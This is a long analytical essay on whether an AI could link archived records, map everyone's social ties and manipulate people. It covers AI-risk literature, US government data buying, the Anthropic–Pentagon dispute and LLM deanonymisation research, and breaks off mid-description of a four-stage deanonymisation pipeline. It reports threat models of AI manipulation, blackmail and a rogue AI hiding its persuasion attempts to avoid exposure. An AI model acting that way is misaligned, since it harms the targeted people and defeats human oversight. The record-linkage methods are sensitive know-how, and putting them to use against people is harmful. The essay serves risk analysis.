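# Could an AI Model Everyone's Social Ties from Archived Records and Use Them to Manipulate People?

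## The scenario and the five steps it requires

In one hypothetical catastrophe from the literature on AI risk, an AI system gathers public and private databases, archived web pages and stored communications. It works out which records belong to which person and models everyone's social ties. It then uses the model to manipulate people, choosing what each of them hears, and from whom, so that they act as the AI or its owner requires.

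Writers on privacy have long asked what companies and governments could do with pooled personal records, and writers on advanced AI have asked whether a system could gain power just by persuading people. The scenario combines these two worries. Parts of it are ordinary advertising or espionage, so it makes little sense to accept or reject it as a whole.

### Four people and a planning vote

Suppose Ana chairs a town's planning committee. Ben is her brother, Chloe is Ben's closest friend, and Dev works with Chloe. A tie between two people can be kinship, friendship, shared work or regular contact. A social graph maps people as points and ties as lines between them. Each step along a tie is a hop, so Ben is one hop from Ana, Chloe is two and Dev is three.

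A phone company's log shows that Ben rang Chloe eleven times last month, always after midnight. The log is metadata, which records who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. What they said is the content, in this case that Ben has gambled away his savings and has not told his sister. Ben also posts on a gamblers' forum under a false name. Deciding that the phone log and a loan file belong to the same person is record linkage, and identifying Ben as the owner of the forum account is deanonymisation.

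A company wants Ana to vote for a warehouse. It can try to persuade her by sending an honest traffic study. Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice with a message, whether by fair or unfair means. The company can also try to manipulate her by forging letters from worried parents, or by timing its appeal for the week when she is too tired to read the file. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Ben's debt gives the company leverage, which is information about a person that someone can use to pressure them.

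Writers use these words differently. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of covert campaigns by states and others, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons and information. It treats threats separately, as coercion, because a threatened person at least knows what is going on. It also points out that true information can be used to manipulate people if it is presented in the right way.

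### A company that models its customers

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), first circulated in 2014, gives the clearest early version of the scenario. Hibbard imagines a corporation named Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion, built into a phone-like device, clothes or jewellery. People use it to order food, make calls, get the news or just chat. Every companion connects to one central server, where an AI combines what it learns about each customer into a model of human society, including detailed maps of friendships, business relations and how individuals influence one another. The AI uses this model to forecast which ideas and products will spread by word of mouth and to work out how to promote them. It also uses the model to promote public policies that suit Omniscience. Hibbard assumes for the story that such accurate forecasting is possible,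 which is an empirical question.

The chief executive cannot follow any of it, gives up, and tells the server to maximise profits.

Hibbard's general mathematics of AI explains how such an order leads to manipulation. The system has a history *h* of its past actions and observations. For each action *a* open to it, a learned model gives the probability ρ(*o* | *ha*) of each possible response *o*. The system scores the action by averaging over the responses:

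*v*(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*)

Here *v*(*hao*) is the value of the situation that would follow, and the system takes whichever action scores highest. Suppose Omniscience would profit from the warehouse, and the model gives a 5% chance that Ana votes yes if her own companion praises the plan, but 15% if Ben's companion brings it up with him before a family lunch. With all else equal, the second action scores three times as high, so the system takes it. It uses the tie between brother and sister to influence her vote without needing an instruction to manipulate anyone.

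Hibbard suggests that at full scale the AI might create a public movement against regulating AI, encourage people's addiction to it, increase social pressure on people who have no companion, and deflect blame for the results. This could happen even if the executive didn't intend it. Customers who had grown fond of their companions would be slow to suspect them.

Omniscience's designers cannot write detailed safeguards into it because they cannot understand its model. Hibbard contrasts it with a self-driving car, whose engineers compile its maps and specify that it waits for the cyclist on its right. A passenger's understanding of the street easily contains everything in the car's model. The Omniscience AI learns its model from data, so no engineer chose its categories, and the model is far too large for a human brain. Hibbard likens understanding it to taking square roots of billion-digit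 numbers in one's head. When the executive tries a broader order, to maximise profits without harming anyone, the server asks whether harm includes hard bargains, selling people things they don't need, or lobbying. Unlimited generosity would bankrupt the company and harm its shareholders. The executive would still have to understand the model to settle these trade-offs.

This argument seems stronger as a reason people couldn't understand the model than as a reason they couldn't control the system. Nobody can calculate a billion-digit square root in their head, but a second computer can check one by squaring it. Similarly, a company could log what its AI companions tell people, or bar them from discussing elections, without understanding the model. Hibbard would probably answer that the AI's actions may be too subtle for people to recognise it as the source of the harm. That is plausible for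 a single remark but less so for a million, which would leave a statistical trace for anyone with access to the logs.

Hibbard's own remedy has the same problem. He proposes an AI that rates outcomes as people would rate them, so it must know every human well enough to predict the value that person would put on any conceivable outcome. Many stand-in programs would converse with people while a separate system observes and builds the model. Hibbard also wants developers to test a candidate AI in a simulated world first, so that people can inspect the futures it would steer towards, and that simulation relies on a model learned in the same way. He admits that the design is extremely intrusive and also manipulative, though the manipulation would be subtle if people dislike open manipulation. He accepts this because he expects any AI above the human level to intrude and manipulate, and he considers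 one built on human values the best available.

In the public-spirited version, the system adds up everyone's ratings with equal weight, after an adjustment in favour of the worst off. A private owner could instead weight the ratings by shareholding, or count only one person's ratings. The system would still watch everyone, because an AI serves its owner better the more it knows about other people.

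Hibbard offers two ways to opt out. A person can refuse the conversations but remain under observation, and the AI still counts their values. Or they can also refuse direct observation, in which case the AI sees them only incidentally, such as when they talk to someone under observation. The AI then gives their values no weight, so their only protection is other people's compassion. Even this second option does little to keep a person's social ties out of the data, because if Ben throws his companion away, Chloe's companion still hears what he tells her.

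### Archives in place of conversations

Omniscience collects its data from people's conversations with it, and because each customer has a companion, the company knows who said what. The archive version of the scenario starts from records that people left behind for other reasons, in systems that nobody designed to work together. This version has no clear originator. Hibbard's tenth chapter already lists web searches, phone locations (which can reveal meetings) and card purchases as a constant temptation to the companies that hold them. A fuller statement appears in *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a forum post from about 2023, judging by its references to Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot. The post argues that any unique identifier, such as a phone number, an email address or a browser's fingerprint, can link one database to another, and that a superintelligent AI could assemble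 the combined database by setting up shell companies to deal with data providers or by hacking the data centres. The author hoped that no such database existed yet.

The post also claims, without any measurement to support it, that whoever held a few of the largest databases would understand people's motives better than those people do. The post focuses on the individual psyche, and the map of who influences whom comes from Hibbard, so the full scenario combines the two.

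Using an archive instead of a companion like Omniscience changes the practical difficulty. An archive covers people who never signed up for anything, and it goes back years. But someone has to link its records to individual people, whereas Omniscience's data is already linked. Records also go out of date. As one reply to the post observes, knowing what a person thought a year ago does not show what they think now. A companion can use a person's response to each remark to correct its model, but an archive provides no such feedback. Omniscience can also reach everyone through a voice they trust on a device they carry. The holder of an archive may know a great deal about Ana and still have no way to send her a message she will believe.

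### How few people would be enough

Most writers on catastrophic AI start with the skill of influencing people and say much less about the records it would draw on. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use this skill to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it prefers. An AI that lacked the skill at first could develop it if it were strong at AI research. But an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the summary quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation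 to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. This doubt applies fairly strongly to manipulation, because the result depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Kaj Sotala argues that an AI need not be superintelligent in every domain to do great damage, if it has one sufficient "crucial capability". He examines social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He also considers outcomes short of world domination, down to a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. The capability the AI needs depends on the defences it faces. Sotala remarks that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start World War III with ordinary human intelligence. An AI that could manipulate that person would therefore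 have little use for a model of everyone else. In another of his cases, an AI officially only advises a corporation but in practice runs it, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply similar reasoning to a rogue AI, one that pursues its own goals against human interests. Until capable robots are common, such an AI would need people to act for it in the physical world, and it would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. In a strongly hierarchical government or company, influencing the leaders would be enough, because they direct everyone below them. The paper's example is a dictator who furthers the AI's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. The AI could also obtain money and blackmail material by hacking.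 Bengio and colleagues illustrate superhuman persuasion with the analogy of an adult talking a child into something against the child's interest, though adults fairly often fail at this.

They also note that trying to persuade the wrong person may reveal part of the plan. This risk grows with the number of people approached. If each person has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the attempt, the chance of exposure is about 5% after five independent approaches and over 99% after five hundred. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could lower the risk by first building trust over a long period, by nudging someone who is already choosing between two options, or by borrowing the methods of spies. A map of ties would also help, since it indicates who is likely to tell whom. But a manipulator that has to stay hidden would still do better to approach a small number of well-chosen targets.

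### Three users and two claims

A company, a state or an AI pursuing its own ends could use such a model, but from very different positions. A company holds its customers' data and already has a channel to them. A state can buy records or demand them, and it has officials who can visit Ana at home. An AI acting for itself would have neither customers nor police, and would have to obtain the records and reach people while avoiding being switched off. Musulan and colleagues attribute online manipulation to governments, political parties, private companies, civil-society groups and people who do it for money, and they treat AI only as a tool these actors use.

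Omniscience falls between these categories because the company owns the system and gave the order, but nobody there chose the harm. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* raises a related concern, that developers could solve "alignment" in some narrow sense and persuasive systems could still do damage. It leaves open whether persuasion is best regarded as a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment, or a factor in how the world might change. Hibbard thinks the more likely danger is AI that enables a small group to gain power over everyone else. Evidence about one kind of user does not apply to another. A secret police force that uses phone records against dissidents can also imprison them, while an AI system that finds someone's home address has shown little more than access to information.

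In the strong version of the scenario, an AI could model everyone and steer them all. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that models of human thinking, "if sufficiently detailed", could "perhaps" let an AI manipulate all of society towards a goal. *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) argues that chaotic dynamics limit how far anyone can predict future events, or even identify the right model of past ones. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is worthless, and more computing power can't supply the missing data. This is a serious objection to the claim that an AI could steer a society over years, but a much weaker objection to the claim that it could guess how one person will answer one message tomorrow.

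The weak claim is that an AI or its owner could profile some people and influence some of them. This is far easier to believe, and the effects could still be serious, depending on who those people are.

### The five steps

Either claim breaks down into the same five steps, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. *Obtain the records.* The evidence is a documented purchase, seizure, leak or lawful holding, together with how many people it covers and what it contains. Commercially available information, personal data that anyone can buy from companies, governments included, counts here. For an AI acting on its own, the relevant evidence is a case where the system got hold of data that no operator had handed to it.

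2. *Link them to persons.* A test has to compare the system's matches with identities that the testers already know. It should report precision, the share of its answers that are right, and recall, the share of all true cases that it finds. The size of the pool matters enormously. A method that wrongly matches one pair in a million sounds excellent, but run against eight billion people it would produce some 8,000 false candidates for every record.

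3. *Map the ties.* Researchers can check inferred ties against a separate source, such as a civil register or people's own accounts of their friends. A log of Ben's calls proves contact. Whether Chloe is his friend, his creditor or his bookmaker is a further inference.

4. *Predict behaviour.* What counts is a forecast about people or periods that the model has not seen, scored against a dull baseline such as age, sex and income. If the ties add nothing to the baseline, the map is useless for this purpose, however complete it is.

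5. *Influence people.* The best evidence is a randomised trial, preferably one that measures what people do and not just what they tell a survey. To show that the profile mattered, the trial must report the personalisation gain: how much more a message tailored to one person achieves than the best untailored message. Documented cases of blackmail or fraud prove that influence happened, but say little about how often it would work.

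The scenario fails for a person if any one of the five steps fails. If each step worked for four people in five, and the failures were independent, the whole chain would work for about a third of humanity (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That would refute the strong claim, but the weak claim could still hold, because a third of humanity is more than two and a half billion people. A user who needed one particular person, such as the holder of a nuclear arsenal, could not tell from the general success rate whether the chain would work for that person.

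### Whether a manipulator needs the archive

The main objection to the scenario is that the first three steps may be wasted effort. A person who spent several years on machine learning for advertising replied to *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* that most people fall into groups, and that it is not hard to match someone to a group and use a strategy that works on it. Ana's own discretion would not protect her, since thousands of people like her have already supplied the data. Another commenter expects that a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read, summarise and write it, could place a person well enough just by talking to them. The same commenter argues that learning about a person has diminishing returns, so the second half of the data improves the model far less than the first. A third reply uses the post's author as an example. The author had believed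 an inflated story about a political consultancy's influence, and nobody had needed an accurate model of the author to plant that belief.

This account of mass persuasion is hard to fault on general grounds. Musulan and colleagues describe manipulators who gather information to target specific individuals and also sort users into types by what is likely to work on them. Trials are needed to find out whether using individual profiles as well as types works much better than using types alone.

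But a type does not include anyone's secrets or ties. A manipulator might use it to guess that a committee chair of Ana's age cares about traffic near the school, but could not use it to learn that her brother gambles, that Chloe knows, or that Dev sits beside Chloe all day and might find out. These facts concern particular people, and no amount of data about similar people will supply them. Ben might reveal the secret in conversation if he came to trust the other party, but Ana couldn't, because she doesn't know it. A manipulator needs the records or an informant to learn such facts, which is why Bengio and colleagues connect blackmail with hacking rather than with eloquence.

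The archive is therefore most useful when the manipulator wants leverage over someone, or wants to know which friend or relative should deliver a message. Both uses fit the weak claim better than the strong one, because pressure on a handful of officials can stay hidden for a long time, while millions of people under the same pressure would soon tell each other about it.

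## Bulk personal data in the United States and the dispute with Anthropic

US government agencies buy personal records in bulk and already hold many more, so they are a good test of the first step, which is obtaining the records. They are human organisations with budgets, lawyers and legal powers.

### What agencies buy

ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a March 2026 court brief, gives a fairly full list. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two non-profits that campaign on privacy, filed it in support of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The brief is advocacy, but much of the list is based on the agencies' own letters and memos.

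The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. The DIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other military bodies also bought access to "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security bought access to a platform that displays social media users' friends, followers and linked accounts, and estimates users' attitudes from the words they use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used utility records, driving licences and number plates to profile millions of residents. Brokers also sell shopping histories. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has said that spies would keep such material in a safe if they had gathered it by traditional methods.

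In January 2022, a panel advising the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, reported on commercially available information. The director's office declassified the report the following year. The panel observed that no government could have forced billions of people to carry trackers or to "log and track most of their social interactions", yet phones, connected cars and web tracking have had that effect. It also warned that a buyer can often identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining it with other data on sale.

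The panel recommended that agencies catalogue what they buy, which suggests they had no complete list. Four years later, in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) was still asking Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases. So nobody outside the agencies can say how many people the purchased records cover. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, gave one indication of scale when it alleged that a single broker, Kochava, and its subsidiary had sold data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, according to IBTimes UK's *Data Brokers Can Now Track You to an Abortion Clinic*.

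### From a phone app to an agency

The data broker X-Mode paid developers to build its code into their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Whenever one of these apps recorded a phone's position, the code sent a copy to X-Mode, which sold the data to US military customers. Each record need contain little more than a device identifier, a position and a time.

US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that makes such records easy to search. According to the ACLU and CDT, the user draws a shape on a map, sees every tracked device inside it, and can then trace where else one of them has been. A user who drew the shape around Chloe's flat could pick out a phone that is often there and trace it to the house where it spends most nights. The record doesn't include Ben's name, but the address is nearly enough to identify him. Two phones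 that are repeatedly in the same place at the same time also suggest a tie between their owners.

Advertisers use the same data. KFF Health News' *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* reports that Chris McQueen, who had finished treatment for leukaemia, kept seeing advertisements for juice cleanses and Mexican clinics during visits to an oncologist. One patient's account can't show which record triggered which advertisement. The profiles built from this data are often poor. Consumer Reports found contradictory and incorrect information in them, according to IBTimes UK, which cites *The Washington Post*.

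Buyers other than the US government can also get this data. Senator Ron Wyden warned the Pentagon in May 2026 that foreign powers were using commercial location data to target American troops. The armed services have since switched off advertising tracking on government-issued devices, but TechRadar's *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* reports that data gathered earlier remains on sale, and that soldiers' personal phones may be producing more. Opting out limits future collection but doesn't remove data that has already been sold. The shell companies imagined in the forum post on privacy would be entering an existing market, though none of these cases involves an AI buying anything for itself.

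### Why a purchase can avoid a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and for most searches the police need a judge's warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection did not cover some records that people share with third parties such as banks and phone companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to apply that rule to a phone company's location records, after police had obtained 127 days of them without a warrant.

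The Defense Intelligence Agency reads *Carpenter* as a narrow decision that does not address purchases. The 2022 report gave several arguments for that reading, including that the seller can consent to the sale without asking the people in the data, and that intelligence work is a special need. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap because it restricts what the government can demand from providers of communication and computing services but does not mention data brokers. An agency may therefore need a warrant to get location data from a provider, but not to buy the same data from a broker. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment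 By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

A ruling in June 2026 may weaken the agencies' position. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a robbery in Virginia, after which police had made Google hand over location data for phones within 150 metres of a credit union. Google's Location History fixed a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some twenty metres. The Court held that obtaining even a short stretch of such data is a search. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the 6–3 decision as a test with two parts: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. (Jake Laperruque is also one of the lawyers on the ACLU and CDT brief.)

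Location data from a weather app seems to pass the first part, and users would have a good argument on the second. But the police compelled Google to hand over data, while a broker sells it willingly, so the argument that the seller consented remains available until a court rejects it.

Other US limits are patchy. The Federal Trade Commission restricted Kochava's sales of sensitive location data in May 2026, but the order binds only Kochava and its subsidiary. Six states ban the sale of precise location data. On 27 September, California's governor vetoed a bill against selling location and other sensitive data. KFF Health News cites a Stanford study in which only 9% of brokers complied with the state's existing privacy law.

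### Files the government already holds

Tax, Social Security and benefit files are more useful for modeling people's social ties than anything a data broker sells. They include names and identity numbers, and people face penalties for lying in them. They also record relationships: tax returns list spouses and dependent children, wage reports show who works for the same employer, and applications for Social Security numbers list the applicants' parents. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits when one agency may share records with another, and the tax code keeps returns confidential unless Congress has made an exception.

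The Trump administration began trying to join these files in 2025. In March the president signed Executive Order 14243, directing agency heads to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records and to seek full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. In June the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team first associated with Elon Musk, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In August Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE had copied a file on more than 300 million people to a poorly secured cloud server. Because the file he described includes parents' names, it could be used to map much of the country's family ties. The agency replied that it knew of no breach.

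Agencies that tried to match records made less progress. ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax agency returned about 47,000, or under 4%, perhaps partly because some requests were too incomplete to match. A federal judge halted the arrangement in November 2025. ICE also reached an agreement to access data on the 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. A judge in California blocked that access for the states that had sued, then allowed ICE to obtain basic details such as addresses. Homeland Security did connect its citizenship-checking system to Social Security data, and NPR reported in September 2025 that officials had already used it to check 33 million voters.

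By the end of 2025, agencies had linked several pairs of databases, mostly for immigration enforcement and checks on voters, but they were still some way from having one file on everyone. Courts seem to have slowed this work at least as much as technical difficulty did, so a later ruling or a new statute could speed it up considerably.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, was about what an AI may do with records like these. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer to deploy frontier AI models on classified government networks.

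The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to an Anthropic court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By the same account, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" in September, and Anthropic then dropped every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from the later appeal ruling, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

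In his statement that day, Amodei wrote that to the extent the surveillance he feared was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes written to keep compromised technology out of government systems. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts.

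District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction on 26 March that blocked one designation and Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Claude. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its ‘arrogance’" in criticising the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that her reasoning also noted the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with the company after the designation. Officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to do that. The statute in her case covers sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin found that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms is not an adversary.

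The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. They also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

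Both rulings can stand together. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader designation, while the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because since 2018 the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

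The government's main argument was about reliability. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. This is close to Hibbard's point about Omniscience, except that here the customer worries about what the developer has put into the model.

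Neither court decided whether an agency may use AI for bulk analysis of purchased records about Americans. Anthropic's refusal also did not take any records away from the Pentagon. Another supplier was available the same day, so one company's refusal could cause some delay and expense, but probably not much more.

### Whether the law already forbids it

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic's surveillance clause was unnecessary. Its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. There is a decent case for this view. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to tap the communications of people inside the United States, and *Chatrie* has since extended constitutional protection to phone location records. It is also fair to ask why a supplier, rather than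 Congress, should decide which lawful uses are too dangerous.

But the rules still allow a lot of collection. Under a 2016 Pentagon manual, information that anyone can buy counts as publicly available, and staff may collect it on Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies have nearly 300,000 such targets and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages between Americans and those targets. The ACLU and CDT add that officials have stretched the meaning of statutes before, reading "relevant" to cover records of nearly every American phone call.

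FBI director Kash Patel says that over 99% of the bureau's searches of Section 702 material follow the rules. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, replies that a secret court ruling faulted agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging these as searches. If so, the 99% figure leaves out the searches most likely to break the rules.

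The claim that US law already forbids mass surveillance therefore holds up fairly well for wiretaps on Americans at home, but poorly for records an agency buys. Anthropic's own limit may have had a different gap. The ACLU and CDT cite a *New York Times* report that the company had not objected to the use of Claude on material collected under the surveillance act.

European law restricts private data collectors more than US law does. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and limits later uses that don't fit the original purpose. An organisation that gets people's data from another source must normally tell them. A company that pooled weather-app positions, loan files and forum posts to model everyone's ties would almost certainly break several of these rules and risk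 fines of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. However, the regulation does not cover national security, and police work falls under a separate directive.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

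Ben's debts might count as such a situation if someone used them to steer Ben. They are less likely to count if someone threatens Ana by saying they will expose his debts, because the weakness isn't hers and she understands what is happening. Ordinary blackmail law would have to cover that case. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its bans matter most for companies.

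### Surveillance and spying

The security researcher Bruce Schneier's distinction between surveillance and spying helps to show what AI changes. In his December 2023 essay "The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying", he imagines hiring a private detective to investigate someone. Surveillance would reveal mostly metadata and location, such as where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, whereas spying would reveal the content of what they said.

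Schneier argues that phones and the internet made surveillance cheap because computers record and sort movements and contacts automatically. They also let an investigator search back in time or look for a pattern without a suspect in mind. Spying on conversations stayed expensive even when they were recorded, because a person still had to listen to them and understand them.

A case in the ACLU and CDT brief shows how restrictive that limit was. The NSA recorded and stored every mobile call into, out of and within the Bahamas, a country of roughly 400,000 people. If each person accounted for ten minutes of calls a day, the agency would have needed over 8,000 people listening in eight-hour shifts, seven days a week, to hear every call.

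Schneier claims that AI removes this limit. A language model can summarise an hour-long meeting on one page, or sort millions of conversations by topic and report who is discussing what. He concedes that these systems miss things and get things wrong, but says people do too.

He seems right about the labour of listening, though checking the results would use up some of the labour saved. A system that wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand would produce 10,000 false leads from ten million conversations, and a police force that has to justify arrests would need staff to go through them. Someone looking for a person to manipulate could be less careful, since a badly aimed message often has little consequence for the sender. In either case, the model can only read what its user has obtained.

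### What remains out of reach

End-to-end encryption keeps much message content out of archives. Services such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company has no readable copy to sell or hand over. The company may still know who wrote to whom and when, so encryption hides people's ties much less well than it hides what they say. Readable copies also exist on both phones and sometimes in backups. An attacker can break into a phone, and AI agents have entered computer systems without permission. But one phone reveals only its owner's side of the social graph, and breaking into everyone's would be far more work than buying a broker's file.

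Companies hold other records and have little reason to pool them. Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon each have different information about Ana, and they compete partly on what they know about their customers. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communication providers from giving customers' messages to the government without legal process. Some of these collections are shrinking. Laperruque and Ringrose note that users' phones now store Location History locally, so Google would have nothing to hand over if the police in Virginia asked again.

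People also say many things that no device records. If Ben tells Chloe about his debts on a walk, with both phones at home, there is nothing for an agency to buy or an AI to read unless Ben or Chloe writes about it later.

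## Language models reading search logs and anonymous posts

A manipulator can do little with records without knowing whose they are. The second step is to link them to people, and in 2026 several research teams measured how well language models do this. In these tests, an AI system read and matched the records, but people chose the task and usually supplied the data. The results therefore apply most directly to a company or state that already holds the records.

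### What old archives hold

Public web archives keep copies of pages after their owners have changed or deleted them. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025. They include old staff lists, club newsletters and wedding announcements, which give people's real names. Other collections hold what people wrote under pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of comment histories from copies of the discussion site Reddit that anyone can download in bulk.

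Leaks and court cases have put whole email archives online, and leaked databases are often easy to link. If Ben gave the same email address to a betting site and a lender, anyone who has both leaks can join his records with a simple database query. But if he used a separate address and a false name on the gamblers' forum, little except the text of his posts connects him to that account. Language models make the most difference in this harder case.

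### Film ratings and phone locations

Researchers knew long before language models that removing names doesn't make records anonymous. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. To put a name to one of those phone records, a searcher must also learn from another source where the person was at four times.

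Netflix published its subscribers' film ratings in 2006, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then matched some of them to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Their method looks for items that two records share and gives more weight to rare ones. Lermen and colleagues adapted it as a baseline for their own tests. For two records *a* and *b*, one version of the score is

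sim(*a*, *b*) = (Σ *w* over attributes in both records) / (Σ *w* over attributes in either record), with *w* = 1 / log(1 + *c*)

Here *c* is the number of users who have the attribute. An attribute shared by 9 people counts four times as much as one shared by 9,999, so two records that both mention an obscure film are more likely to match than two that both mention *Titanic*.

This method needs data that is already in a table. Ben's complaints about a bad night at the races are free text, and until recently a person had to read them to extract the information.

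Language models can also match people to records in a table. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave two models a few slightly altered ratings from one Netflix subscriber and asked them to find that subscriber among 1,000 records. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 79.2% of the time. The older method was correct 56.0% or 60.2% of the time, depending on how large a mismatch in dates it allowed. Claude 4.5 did worse than either, at 53.3%, and with eight ratings every method scored above 97%. The improvement in accuracy is therefore fairly narrow. The models save more labour, because they needed only general instructions in plain English.

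### From a post to a name in four stages

Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage system for text. In the first stage, *extract*, a language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal about them. From Ben's posts, it might note a small northern town, a job driving a delivery van and a sister in local politics.

The second stage is *search*. A model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing these lists takes little computation, so a computer can narrow tens of thousands of candidates to the closest hundred or so.

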